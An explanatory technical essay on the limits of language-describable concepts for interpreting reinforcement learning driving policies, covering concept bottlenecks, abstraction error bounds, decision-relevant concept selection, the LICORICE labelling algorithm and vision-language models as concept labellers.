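# Limits of language-describable concepts for interpreting reinforcement learning policies in autonomous driving and other sensor-rich settings

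## Policies, sensors and concepts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its parameters to collect more reward in future. Training produces a *policy*, a function that maps the program's observations to an action or a probability distribution over actions. Researchers have trained policies to play video games, control robots and drive cars. The policy is usually a neural network, and an engineer who inspects its parameters will not learn why the car braked.

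One way to make a policy intelligible is to describe its decisions through *concepts*, which are properties of a situation that people have words for, such as "close to cyclist". This works well in small games because a few words cover nearly everything relevant to the next move. It is harder in driving, and explaining why requires the basic terms of reinforcement learning and an outline of what goes into a driving policy.

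### A street scene in the terms of reinforcement learning

A car drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) along a two-lane street. A bus stands at a stop 45 m ahead in the same lane. A cyclist 20 m ahead of the car rides in the same direction at 5 m/s, and a pedestrian waits at the kerb next to the bus. The car can brake, hold its speed or pull out into the oncoming lane.

The *state*, written s, is the full configuration of the world at one moment, with everyone's position and speed and the layout of the road. The *action*, a, is what the car does next, such as applying a steering angle and an acceleration. Each action leads, with some probability, to a new state and brings a *reward*, a number that the designers compute from what happened. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving simulator in which the reward is a sum that increases when the car reaches waypoints or the goal and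 decreases when it collides, leaves the road or crosses a stop line on red.

Later rewards count for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the reward once for every step of delay, so a reward t steps away enters the total with weight γᵗ. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard definition, which written out is

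Q(s, a) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a,

where R is the reward and E the average over everything that may happen.

Suppose the policy selects an action ten times a second, γ is 0.95 and a collision gives a reward of −100. The gap to the cyclist shrinks by 10 m per second, so if the car neither brakes nor steers, it hits him after 2 seconds, or 20 decisions. The crash then contributes −100 × 0.95²⁰, or about −36, to the value of holding speed. If braking avoids the crash and loses only a little time, it has a higher action value, and training makes the policy more likely to brake.

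A car's sensors never capture the whole state. They miss a pedestrian hidden behind a bus, for example, even though she is part of that state. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, describe such problems as partially observable, meaning that the agent receives an observation that depends, with some randomness, on a hidden state. Formulas for concept-based policies often use s for both the state and the observation, and in a car s then means the observation.

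### From camera and lidar to the steering wheel

For more than two decades, the dominant design for a self-driving car was a chain of modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes each module in turn. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) deliver raw data. A localisation layer compares the data with a map to work out where the car is. Perception detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and velocities, and prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. The *planner* then chooses a trajectory for the car, and the control layer turns the trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. On the street with the bus, the planner in such a chain receives entries like "cyclist, 20 m ahead, 5 m/s" instead of pixels.

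End-to-end systems replace the chain with one network that maps sensor data to steering and acceleration, with all of its layers trained together. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-phase training method in which the network first learns to imitate human drivers, then improves its handling of rare and dangerous situations through reinforcement learning.

Some policies are hybrids that plan from both named road features and images. The network in *RAD* (2025) converts images from several cameras into a top-down representation of the street and extracts lane lines, road boundaries and traffic signals from it. It passes these, along with the images and information about other road users, to a planning stage that outputs probabilities over actions. Its fine-tuning combines reinforcement learning with human demonstrations.

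The input to a driving policy can take very different forms. Yin and colleagues trained policies on the same driving task with two kinds of input, which makes the contrast unusually clear. One policy receives an object list with the position, orientation, velocity and size of the nearest road users, along with lane geometry, stop lines and the state of traffic lights. The list comes directly from the simulator, so it includes exact speeds and even road users that no camera on the car could detect. The other policy receives images from the car's viewpoint, in which walls hide what is behind them, a distant cyclist takes up only a few pixels, and distances are not given in metres.

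After 50 billion simulated steps, the image policy drove nearly as well as the policy with the list. But the images were flat-coloured shapes without textures or lighting, and a real street is much harder to interpret.

A top-down image is a type of input that falls between the list and the camera view. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a growing number of policies in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, take a top-down image of lanes, vehicles and signals. Some designs add obstacle distances from lidar.

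Whether a policy receives an object list or images greatly affects how easily it can be explained in words. "Close to cyclist" can be calculated in one line from two positions in an object list, but recognising it in images requires training a network.

### The concept bottleneck

Formally, a concept is a function from states to values. Raman and colleagues use the yes-or-no form, c: S → {0, 1}, where S is the set of all states, and they note that their results extend to continuous values such as a distance. The fixed set of concepts in which an explanation may be given is the *concept vocabulary*. For the street with the bus, an engineer might write six:

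| Concept | Test | Value in the scene |
|---|---|---|
| approaching stopped vehicle | a stationary vehicle within 50 m ahead, in the car's lane | 1 |
| close to cyclist | a cyclist within 25 m | 1 |
| pedestrian at kerb | a person within 1 m of the edge of the road, up to 50 m ahead | 1 |
| oncoming lane clear | no vehicle in the opposite lane within 100 m | 1 |
| driving fast | the car's speed is above 10 m/s | 1 |
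| bus pulling out | the bus signals that it is about to leave the stop | 0 |

The thresholds are arbitrary, but somebody has to choose them.

A *concept bottleneck* is a layer of such values through which all information must pass before the network produces its output. The design comes from supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples rather than from reward. Models that based their predictions on human-specified attributes existed by 2009, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived and named the idea. Its method turns almost any network into a bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a penalty for each unit whose value differs from its concept's label.

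The experiments covered two tasks. In one, the model graded arthritis in knee x-rays using 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs; in the other, it identified 200 species of bird using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On the x-rays, the jointly trained version was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network (a root mean square error of 0.418 against 0.441), and on the birds it erred in 19.9% of cases against 17.5%. However, the conditions were favourable. Each task requires one answer about one still image, and radiologists assign the arthritis grade by looking at the same attributes the model used, so the vocabulary was complete or nearly complete before training.

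Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, and Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, put the same layer into policies for games. Let g be the *concept predictor*, which estimates the concept values from the input, and f the part that chooses an action from them. The policy is then

π(s) = f(g(s)).

On the street, g returns the six values (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0), and f picks an action from those six numbers and nothing else. Training minimises a joint loss,

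L = L_RL + λL_C.

L_RL is whatever loss the reinforcement learning algorithm uses to increase the policy's reward. L_C is the total error of g's concept predictions against the correct labels, measured, for example, by squared error for a distance and logarithmic loss for a yes-or-no concept. The coefficient λ sets the weight of L_C relative to L_RL. If λ is too small, g can improve the task score by distorting its concept predictions. Koh and colleagues saw this in an x-ray model with λ = 0.01, where replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse.

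L_C also requires labels for the states the policy visits during training. Ye and colleagues name autonomous driving as a field where the environment does not provide these labels automatically.

The bottleneck discards information by design. Six yes-or-no concepts allow at most 2⁶ = 64 descriptions of the street. If the units hold only zeros and ones, f must treat all states with the same description alike. A cyclist at 24 m and a cyclist at 6 m are both "close", so the policy cannot brake harder for the nearer one. How much this can reduce the policy's performance depends on the *abstraction error*, the largest difference in action values between two states with the same description.

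### Concepts on the path to the action, and concepts read off afterwards

The other option is to train a small separate model, a *probe*, to detect concepts in the network's internal activations. Glanois and colleagues use "interpretability" for a property of the model itself and "explainability" for an external operation, usually on a finished model, so probes fall under explainability. Because a probe leaves the policy unchanged, it doesn't reduce performance, which is an advantage when the policy already drives well.

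But only the bottleneck guarantees that the concept values determine the action, because in π(s) = f(g(s)) the input affects the output only through those values. An engineer can perform an *intervention* by setting "close to cyclist" to 0 and holding the other five values fixed. Any change in the action is then the effect of that one value. A successful probe shows that the network carries the information somewhere, but the layers that choose the action may ignore it.

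Koh and colleagues describe a simple case in which a network predicts the concepts on one branch and the answer on another. Its concept predictions can be excellent, but overwriting them does not change the answer.

They also measured how well linear probes recover concepts from ordinary networks. On the bird data, the probes got about 9% of concept values wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck. They consider high accuracy necessary but not sufficient for a sound after-the-fact interpretation, since nobody knows how to edit the activations so that only one concept changes.

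Whether a policy has to use its concepts depends on where they are in the network, not on when they were added. CW-Net, a concept module for a real self-driving car, was added to an existing planner, but the last part of the planner has to use the module's concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. A policy with extra unnamed channels beside the concepts loses part of this guarantee, even if the concepts were there from the start of training.

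The guarantee also covers only the numbers in the units, not the names that people attach to them. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the concepts in such models did not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in the input. A unit labelled "close to cyclist" might respond to the paint of a cycle lane, and the explanation would then mislead even though the action did depend on the unit.

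### Stating a concept, labelling it, using it

It is easy to slide from "people have a word for this" to "the policy decides by it". Two gaps lie in between.

Two people who label the same video of a person at the kerb may well disagree about whether "the pedestrian is about to cross", even though the phrase is clear. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on concept bottlenecks, separates the semantics of concepts (which ones to use and what they mean) from their *grounding* (how a model detects them in data). According to the survey, earlier work had largely left this distinction implicit.

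The bird labels, even for concepts as simple as wing colour, were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote per species. If more than half the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. This works because birds of the same species look alike. It has no obvious equivalent on a street, where pedestrians can act completely differently in two scenes with a stopped bus.

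People can reliably label a concept that the policy does not use. For example, anyone can label whether a bus is red, but a good driving policy does not need that information. Determining whether the policy uses a concept requires an intervention.

Grupen did so in a cooking game in which two agents share a kitchen and deliver tomato soup, with ten trained policies and 100 test runs for each. The intervention overwrote everything each agent's bottleneck contained about its partner. The reward collapsed when the agents had divided the work between them, but it did not fall when each cooked alone on its own side of the kitchen. Only the policy that divided the work depended on these concepts, although their names and labels were the same in both cases.

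A policy can also depend on a quantity that has no name. For example, a driving policy might brake according to some combination of gap, closing speed and road curvature, and no list of named concepts would then include what caused the braking.

Grupen's games contain few objects and supply the correct concept values at every step. A car on the street with the bus has neither advantage. Its sensors produce pixels and laser returns, and someone must first find the pattern in them that "close to cyclist" stands for. If the cyclist's line shifts by half a metre, the right action can change while all six concepts keep their values. The bus, the cyclist and the pedestrian can also all move at once, so the right action may depend on their relative positions two seconds from now, which no concept about a single object at a single moment can express.

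## When a set of concepts is enough

A set of concepts may give different states the same description, as the six street concepts do with near and far cyclists. This does no harm if the same action is right in all of those states. If the right actions differ, confusing the states can cause anything from a slightly later arrival to a crash.

Raman and colleagues quantify that loss by treating a set of concepts as a *state abstraction*, a function that groups states and discards the differences within each group. State abstraction predates concept-based policies, and its theory already includes guarantees about how much reward a policy can lose.

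### Measuring what a description hides

The *Q-distance* between two states is the largest gap between their action values, taken over all actions:

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|.

If the distance is zero, every action is worth the same in both states, and a policy loses nothing by confusing them. In these terms, the abstraction error of a concept predictor g is

ε(g) = max D(s, s′) over all pairs with g(s) = g(s′).

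The action values come from a reference policy, which is the best possible policy in the theory and a network trained without concepts in practice.

The six concepts can describe two scenes identically even though the cyclist is 24 m ahead in one and 12 m ahead in the other. Suppose braking now has a value of 8 in both scenes. Holding speed has a value of 9 when the cyclist is 24 m away, because the car can still brake a moment later, but only 2 when he is 12 m away. These numbers are invented. The values differ by 0 for braking and by 7 for holding speed, so the abstraction error is 7. A policy that receives the distance would hold speed in the far scene and brake in the near one, for an average value of 8.5 if the scenes are equally common. A policy that receives only the description must act the same way in both. If it always brakes, its average value is 8, which is 0.5 lower.

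That average depends on how often each scene occurs, whereas ε does not. Suppose that 99% of cases are far scenes. Always braking then loses 0.99 on average and always holding speed loses 0.06, so training favours holding speed. The policy's average reward looks excellent, but it also holds speed in the near scene, where it loses 6. An engineer who knew that ε was 7 would have reason to look for the dangerous pair, so a worst-case measure suits driving even though it often exaggerates the loss.

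### The four-state example

Raman and colleagues illustrate the idea with a ring of four states numbered 1 to 4. The agent can move left, move right or stay. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it starts in state 1 or 3, and nothing otherwise. They compare two concepts, "the number is even" and "the number is a multiple of three", and report a reward of 9.5 for a policy that receives only the first and 9.1 for a policy that receives only the second. Both figures fit a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

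With the parity concept, the agent can stay whenever the number is odd and collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. When the number is even, it moves to a neighbouring state, which is always odd, and gets 0.9 × 10 = 9. The average over the four starting states is 9.5, and no policy can do better.

With the other concept, only state 3 has its own description. The agent can stay there for a return of 10, but it must use the same action in states 1, 2 and 4. Staying would leave it in 2 and 4 without reward, so it should move, for example to the right. From state 2 it reaches state 3 in one step, for a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. From state 1 it collects 1 and passes through state 2, for 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. State 4 is the farthest from state 3 and gives 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19. The average over the four states is 9.07.

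The abstraction errors follow from the action values of the best policy. Staying is worth 10 in an odd state and 8.1 in an even one, while moving is worth 9.1 and 9. An odd and an even state are therefore 1.9 apart, and two states of the same parity are 0 apart. It helps to add a third concept, "the number is at most 2", to the comparison:

| Concept | Groups of states | Abstraction error | Best average reward with one action per group |
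|---|---|---|---|
| even | {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 0 | 9.5 |
| multiple of three | {3} and {1, 2, 4} | 1.9 | 9.07 |
| at most 2 | {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 1.9 | 7.03 |

The last two concepts have the same abstraction error, yet one reduces performance by 0.43 and the other by nearly 2.5. So an error of zero guarantees that using the vocabulary does not reduce performance, but a positive error does not determine the size of the reduction.

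The table also shows why the definition of "enough" matters. *Escaping Local Views* (2026), which studies policies for several agents, evaluates concepts by how much information they keep about the global state. Its training method computes a code from the concepts and tries to reconstruct the state from that code. The code cannot contain anything about the state that the concepts lack, so better reconstruction raises a lower bound on the information in the concepts. By this criterion, "even" and "at most 2" are equally good because each splits four equally likely states in half, which provides one bit, but one of them supports the best possible policy and the other loses a quarter of the reward.

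Supervised learning has a criterion closer to the task. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes a concept set as complete when I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, where Y is the label, X the input and C the concepts. This means that once the concepts are known, the input adds almost no information about the label. A vocabulary for classifying animals fails this test if it lacks "scales" and some of the animals are reptiles. But the measure averages over cases and does not account for how serious an error is, so a rare confusion that causes a crash would barely affect it.

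### A weak guarantee

Let V*(s) be the total reward that the best policy can expect from state s, and V_c(s) the total for the best policy that receives only the concepts. Raman and colleagues state the following bound for every state:

V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)².

They take it from Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, who replace the original problem with a smaller one. Each group of states becomes a single state, whose rewards and transitions are weighted averages over its members. The proof then has three steps:

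1. Averaging can distort the action values by ε at each step. Over the discounted future these distortions add up to at most ε/(1 − γ).
2. A policy that relies on the distorted values may overrate one action and underrate another, so its choice can be worse than the best one by 2ε/(1 − γ).
3. It can repeat the mistake at every step, which brings in another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

If ε is zero, the loss is zero, but otherwise the bound is usually too loose to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and an abstraction error of ε = 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.99)² = 200, although no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Abel and colleagues call the bound meaningless once it reaches the maximum value, so with these rewards and γ = 0.99, it is informative only when ε is below 0.005. In the four-state example, the bound allows a loss of 380 for the multiple-of-three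 concept, while the actual average loss is 0.43.

Raman and colleagues think a tighter bound would be difficult to obtain because the squared term is standard in this theory. But much of the looseness comes from solving the averaged problem, not from the vocabulary. Suppose a policy picks one state from each group and takes that state's best action throughout the group. In any other state of the group, the value of each action differs by at most ε, so the chosen action falls short of the best one by at most 2ε. Over the discounted future, these losses add up to at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 in the example above instead of 200.

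Learning algorithms differ in a similar way. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2019) studies episodes of fixed length H. Its algorithm eventually loses reward proportional to ε per step, while many common methods can lose reward proportional to εH per step. A concept-based policy may therefore perform badly because of its training method, even when its concepts are adequate. The paper calls a grouping "sufficient" only when ε = 0. For any larger ε, there are problems in which no algorithm restricted to the groups finds the best policy.

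### Choosing concepts from a bank

Raman and colleagues' more practical result is a method for choosing concepts, *decision-relevant selection* (DRS), which selects at most k concepts from a bank of K candidates. The engineer first trains an ordinary policy without concepts and records the states it visits. A second network estimates the action values, which give the Q-distance for each pair of recorded states. An optimisation program then searches for the set of concepts that leaves the smallest total Q-distance between states with the same description. The set must also give different descriptions to the states in at least a share ρ of the pairs where the ordinary policy takes different actions. The engineer then trains a new policy on the selected concepts.

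In the four-state world with k = 1, four pairs contain one odd and one even state, and the two states in each pair are 1.9 apart. Parity separates all four pairs, so the total distance across the pairs left together is 0. Each of the other two concepts leaves two of these pairs together, for a total of 3.8, so DRS selects parity.

This program minimises a sum, but the abstraction error is a maximum. Raman and colleagues prove that DRS finds the smallest possible abstraction error for k concepts if ρ is zero and the program can count a pair as separated only when it has also separated every pair that is further apart. In their experiments, they drop this ordering rule, which they found too strict, and set ρ to 0.75, so the theorem does not cover the runs they report. They also prove that if every action-value estimate is within δ of the true value, the abstraction error of the selected set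 is at most 4δ above the minimum.

All of this assumes that the concept values are correct. A second version, DRS-log, allows for imperfect predictors and assumes that their errors are random and independent. Suppose two states differ in a concept and its predictor is right with probability p. The predictions still differ if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.905 for a predictor with 95% accuracy and 0.745 for one with 85%. Two concepts at 85% that both distinguish the states do better than one at 95%, because the probability that at least one still differs is 1 − 0.255² ≈ 0.935. DRS-log can therefore favour some redundancy. On a car, however, low sun could spoil several predictions in the same frame, and redundancy would then help less than calculated under independence.

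If concept predictors can err in any state, no selection method can guarantee a low abstraction error. Suppose an engineer adds the concept "cyclist within 15 m", which separates the two cyclist scenes. Its predictor might be right in 99.9% of states but wrong in the scene where the cyclist is 12 m away. Both scenes then have the same description again, and the abstraction error returns to 7. More generally, Raman and colleagues prove in a lemma that an adversary who may flip each concept in a small share of states can always raise the abstraction error to the largest Q-distance between any two states. The adversary finds the two states that are furthest apart and, in one of them, flips every concept that separates them. High average accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a serious error in a rare state.

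### What the experiments found

Raman and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in MiniGrid it fetches a key and opens a door. The other three are the video games Pong and Boxing and a simulator of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. The concepts are thresholds on quantities, such as "ball velocity below −1", with 12 candidates in CartPole, 44 in MiniGrid and 228 in Pong. In the main comparison, they selected a quarter of the candidates for each environment and repeated every run with six random seeds.

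The three alternatives were a random choice, a "variance" method that prefers concepts whose values vary most across states, and a "greedy" method that prefers concepts that individually explain the most variation in action values. With correct concept values, DRS beat the best alternative by 159% in CartPole, 44% in the insulin simulator, 28% in MiniGrid and 5% in Boxing, but it did poorly in Pong. When networks predicted the concepts from images, DRS and DRS-log were the best or close to the best in all four environments tested, including Pong, and were at least 58% ahead in CartPole.

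The reversal in Pong is odd because predicted concepts should be no more useful than correct ones. Raman and colleagues suggest that the selected concepts make better use of uncertainty. Another possibility is that their policies received the predictors' continuous scores instead of zeros and ones. A score near the threshold may show roughly where the ball is, which gives the policy more information than the concept's name does.

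The concepts DRS selected make sense. In MiniGrid, it chose three of the four concepts for the direction the agent faces, while the variance and greedy methods chose none of them. The agent needs to know which way it is facing to plan a route to the key. DRS also selected concepts that led to the best achievable performance when its reference policy, the ordinary MiniGrid policy, was poor because it had trained for only 100,000 steps. The greedy and variance methods were at least 18% worse in that case.

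To test interventions, Raman and colleagues deliberately undertrained the policies and predictors, then replaced a random half of the concept predictions with correct values. Policies with DRS concepts earned 87% more reward than the best alternative in MiniGrid and 40% more in CartPole, but only 4% more in Pong and 0.5% more in Boxing. The accompanying theorem assumes that a concept set with an equal or lower abstraction error than another always earns at least as much reward. The four-state world violates this assumption, because "multiple of three" and "at most 2" have equal errors but very different rewards. The evidence that DRS concepts make interventions more effective therefore comes from the experiments.

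On the bird images that Koh and colleagues used, DRS picked the same 112 of 312 attributes that people had selected by hand. The much simpler variance method also picked those 112, so we can't learn much from this result about the value of measuring decisions.

These tasks are very different from driving. Each contains only a few objects, and the simulators supply the quantities used to build the concepts. The number of distinct descriptions also stayed small. Pong's 228 concepts allow 2²²⁸ combinations, but only 1,951 occurred in 200,000 steps. DRS can only consider pairs of states that the ordinary policy visited, so a driving policy that rarely meets a cyclist at 12 m would provide few examples of the most important pair.

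### Missing, misread and mismatched concepts

People who say a vocabulary is too poor to explain a policy may mean any of three problems, each of which needs a different fix.

Sometimes the vocabulary has no concept for a distinction that matters. To check for this, an engineer can train a policy on the correct value of every concept and compare it with a well-trained policy that isn't limited to those concepts. A lasting gap in performance suggests that the vocabulary is missing something. In CartPole, policies with only two concepts never scored above 38 on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding concepts from the bank can help there, but DRS chooses only from a bank that a person or a language model has already written. Before the optimisation starts, it also merges states that the entire bank describes identically. If no candidate concept mentions a wet road, DRS will neither add one nor report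 that it is missing.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete in real data, because labels are costly and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. Automatically generated lists have not solved the problem, since models built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. An engineer can add a concept if people have words for the missing distinction, but otherwise the remaining option is to add an unnamed channel to the model.

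In other cases the vocabulary includes the right concept, but the predictor often gets it wrong. Replacing the predictions with correct values should then restore the reward. This problem also appears in CartPole, where the score was 43 with 85% accurate predictors and 77 with 95% accurate predictors and three concepts. The training curves in MiniGrid help distinguish inaccurate predictions from missing concepts, because more accurate predictors mainly made training faster, while more concepts raised the final performance. Fixing inaccurate predictions requires better sensors or more labelled examples, rather than new concepts.

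A set of concepts can support a good policy without describing the policy under study, and this is the hardest problem to notice. In the ring of four states, for example, a trained network could stay put in odd states and otherwise move to state 1, going left from state 2 and right from state 4. It would earn 9.5, the maximum, and the parity concept has an abstraction error of 0. But parity gives states 2 and 4 the same description, so no rule based on parity can predict which way the network will move from them. A policy built on parity would earn just as much but behave differently.

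The usual scores for concept models do not reveal this mismatch. Espinosa Zarlenga lists three: whether the model's answers are right, whether its concept predictions are right, and whether its answers agree with an expert's once it has the correct concepts. All three compare the concept model with the truth or with an expert, not with the network to be explained.

DRS comes closer because it must separate a share ρ of the recorded pairs of states in which the original network acts differently. At ρ = 1, the selected concepts could reproduce the network's choices in those states. The experiments used ρ = 0.75, so a quarter of the pairs can remain merged. The last step of DRS also trains a new policy on the concepts. If a manufacturer did this with a driving network, the explanation would apply to the new policy and would help a passenger only if the car ran that policy.

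## From raw sensor data to named concepts

Choosing concepts from a bank, as DRS does, assumes that someone can already compute their values. In Pong this is easy because the game stores the ball's position. A full-HD frame from a car's camera contains three colour values for each of about two million pixels, but it does not directly record the distance to a cyclist.

### Why pixels and laser points need labels

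In a simple model of a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object W metres wide at a distance of d metres covers 1,000 × W/d pixels. A cyclist 0.6 m wide covers 30 pixels at 20 m and 12 pixels at 50 m. If a network underestimates the cyclist's width in the image by one pixel, its distance estimate rises from 20 m to 20.7 m, or from 50 m to 54.5 m. A child cyclist half as wide covers the same 30 pixels at 10 m, so the network also has to recognise whether the cyclist is an adult or a child to estimate the distance.

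Speed is harder to estimate because it requires two distances. Suppose the network estimates the distance twice, 0.1 seconds apart, and each estimate may be wrong by half a metre. The difference can then be wrong by a metre, which makes the speed wrong by 10 m/s, twice the cyclist's actual speed. Waiting longer between the two distance estimates reduces the speed error but delays the speed estimate.

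Lidar measures distance directly, but it returns a cloud of points without object labels. Further processing is needed to work out which points belong to a cyclist and which to the bus behind him, and there are fewer points to work with when an object is farther away.

A network can learn all this from examples, but someone must first choose the concepts and label the examples. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) automates both jobs with vision-language models, which are trained on images and text and can answer questions about a picture. For a skiing game, GPT-4o proposed features such as the position of the next gate and the skier's horizontal speed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote code to calculate these features from an image already divided into objects. The method uses code because vision-language models tend to make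 up values when they read them directly from an image.

The code was about 20,000 times too slow for reinforcement learning, so a small network learned to imitate it from 7,000 images per environment. On most yes-or-no features, the network matched the code more than 95% of the time. This agreement doesn't measure how often the code itself was right. In some of the example images given to the model, the skier was labelled as decoration.

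### LICORICE: spending a small label budget well

Labelling every state that a policy visits takes a lot of work. In the five games that Ye and colleagues used, an earlier method with no limit on labels used 1 to 15 million. At ten seconds per state, a person would take about 11,000 hours, or more than five working years, to label the 4 million states for an image version of CartPole.

Labelling a few hundred states at the start takes little effort, but it also fails, because those states leave out situations the policy encounters later. A policy that crashes within 50 m early in training never reaches the bus, so the labelled frames contain no pedestrians beside one. Once the policy has learned to drive that far, the predictor has to label scenes unlike any it was trained on.

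LICORICE, the algorithm of Ye and colleagues, therefore spreads its budget over several rounds of training. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy plays the game and collects unlabelled states. The algorithm keeps each state with a probability of only 2% or 10%, depending on the game, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and a second label would add little. It collects 4 or 10 times as many candidates as it can afford to label.
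2. Five concept predictors, trained separately on the labels gathered so far, predict the concepts for every candidate. The algorithm requests labels where they disagree most and retrains the five after each batch.
3. The policy's own concept predictor, g, trains on all the labels from this and earlier rounds.
4. The algorithm freezes g and trains f, the part that chooses actions, to increase the reward. The improved policy collects the states for the next round.

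For yes-or-no concepts and others with separate categories, the disagreement in a state s is

α(s) = 1 − (votes for the most popular value)/N,

where N is the number of predictors. If three of the five predict "close to cyclist" and two predict the opposite, α is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If all five agree, it is 0. For continuous concepts, the algorithm uses the variance of the five predictions instead.

Freezing g also prevents the reward from distorting the concept predictions, which can happen under the joint loss. But the voting cannot detect errors that all five predictors share. If they have all learned from similar daytime frames and make the same mistake at night, they agree, so the algorithm does not obtain the label that would correct them.

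### What the labels bought

Ye and colleagues tested LICORICE on images from CartPole, Boxing, Pong and two small grid worlds, DoorKey (another key-and-door task) and DynamicObstacles (in which the agent avoids moving balls). The table gives rewards as a share of the reward of a policy trained on the correct concept values.

| Environment | Concepts | Labelled states | Reward with exact labels | Concept error | Reward with GPT-4o labels | Error of GPT-4o's labels |
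|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 100% | 0.02 (squared) | 6% | 0.24 (squared) |
| DoorKey | 12 | 300 | 99% | 5% | 83% | 30% |
| DynamicObstacles | 11 | 300 | 99% | 0% | 88% | 13% |
| Boxing | 8 | 3,000 | 100% | 5% | 22% | 82% |
| Pong | 7 | 5,000 | 100% | 24% | 13% | 87% |

With the same number of labels, the best of three simpler ways to allocate them reached 36% in CartPole and 89% in DoorKey. In the other three environments, it came within a few points of LICORICE. Each labelled state includes a value for every concept, so the 300 states in DoorKey contain 3,600 values.

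The "exact" labels in these experiments come from the environments' source code or, in Boxing and Pong, from positions reconstructed from the running game, not from human labellers. Neither source is available for a real street. The results therefore show how few correct labels the method needs, but not how hard it would be to get them from people, who get tired and disagree with each other.

Which step helps most depends on the game. With a single round, the CartPole reward fell to 53%. Without the thinning of similar frames, the DoorKey reward fell to 78%. Without the voting, the DynamicObstacles reward averaged 58%, but the five runs varied so much that a few failures could account for the drop. The concept error in those runs was still zero, which can happen because the error covers only the states that each policy visits, and a policy that stays in a corner visits only easy ones.

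A high reward does not prove that a policy's concepts are right. In Pong, with 1,000 labels, the policy earned 99% of the reference reward even though its predictor got 65% of the concept values wrong. Some of those errors are probably small, because the concepts have between 88 and 704 possible values and a ball position that is off by one counts as wrong, whereas Boxing allows an error of five pixels. Even so, an engineer could detect the errors only by comparing the predictions with the labels.

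To test interventions, Ye and colleagues corrupted the concept values in every environment except Pong, adding noise in CartPole and changing each concept with a probability of 20% in the rest. The reward dropped sharply, then recovered as they restored the correct values one concept at a time. In two DoorKey examples, correcting only the value for whether the door was open changed the agent's next move. These tests confirm that the policies use their concepts, at least when the correct values are available to restore.

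### GPT-4o as the labeller

Ye and colleagues also replaced the exact labels with answers from GPT-4o, a vision-language model released in 2024. This worked fairly well in the two grid worlds, where the prompt could describe every cell and symbol. It failed in the other three environments.

In CartPole, GPT-4o estimated the cart's position and the pole's angle with a mean squared error of 0.01 each. Although it received four consecutive frames, its errors were 0.31 for the cart's velocity and 0.63 for the pole's angular velocity. The right action depends on whether the pole is falling or swinging back up, which can't be determined from its angle alone. Accurate position and angle labels were therefore not enough, and the policy earned 6% of the reference reward.

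Adding more of these labels did not reliably help. In Boxing, the reward fell from 34% with 1,000 labels to 22% with 3,000. In DynamicObstacles, it fell from 93% with 200 labels to 88% with 300. These differences may partly be chance, but extra labels from the same annotator can also repeat its mistakes, so a predictor trained on them gets better at imitating the annotator even where the annotator is wrong.

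*CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids relying on such labels when the policy acts. Its robot-arm policies learn to reproduce object outlines drawn by a vision-language model, which shapes the network's internal features without making the outlines an input. With these imperfect outlines, CDE beat every alternative, including a policy that received the outlines directly, in four of five simulated tasks. However, the method gives up the guarantee that a bottleneck provides.

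### How well newer models label driving scenes

GPT-4o's failures in 2024 are weak evidence of what a current model can do, and street scenes look very different from Pong. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026) asked more than 25 models from 2024 to mid-2025 to classify short sequences of frames from a car's camera. They report F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect.

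The models scored between 0.61 and 0.90 on whether a traffic light was present, but only 0.12 to 0.32 on the car's speed and 0.07 to 0.25 on its acceleration. Overall accuracy was higher with frames one second apart than with frames 0.2 seconds apart (59% against 51%), probably because more had visibly changed between them. However, a car moving at 15 m/s travels 15 m in one second.

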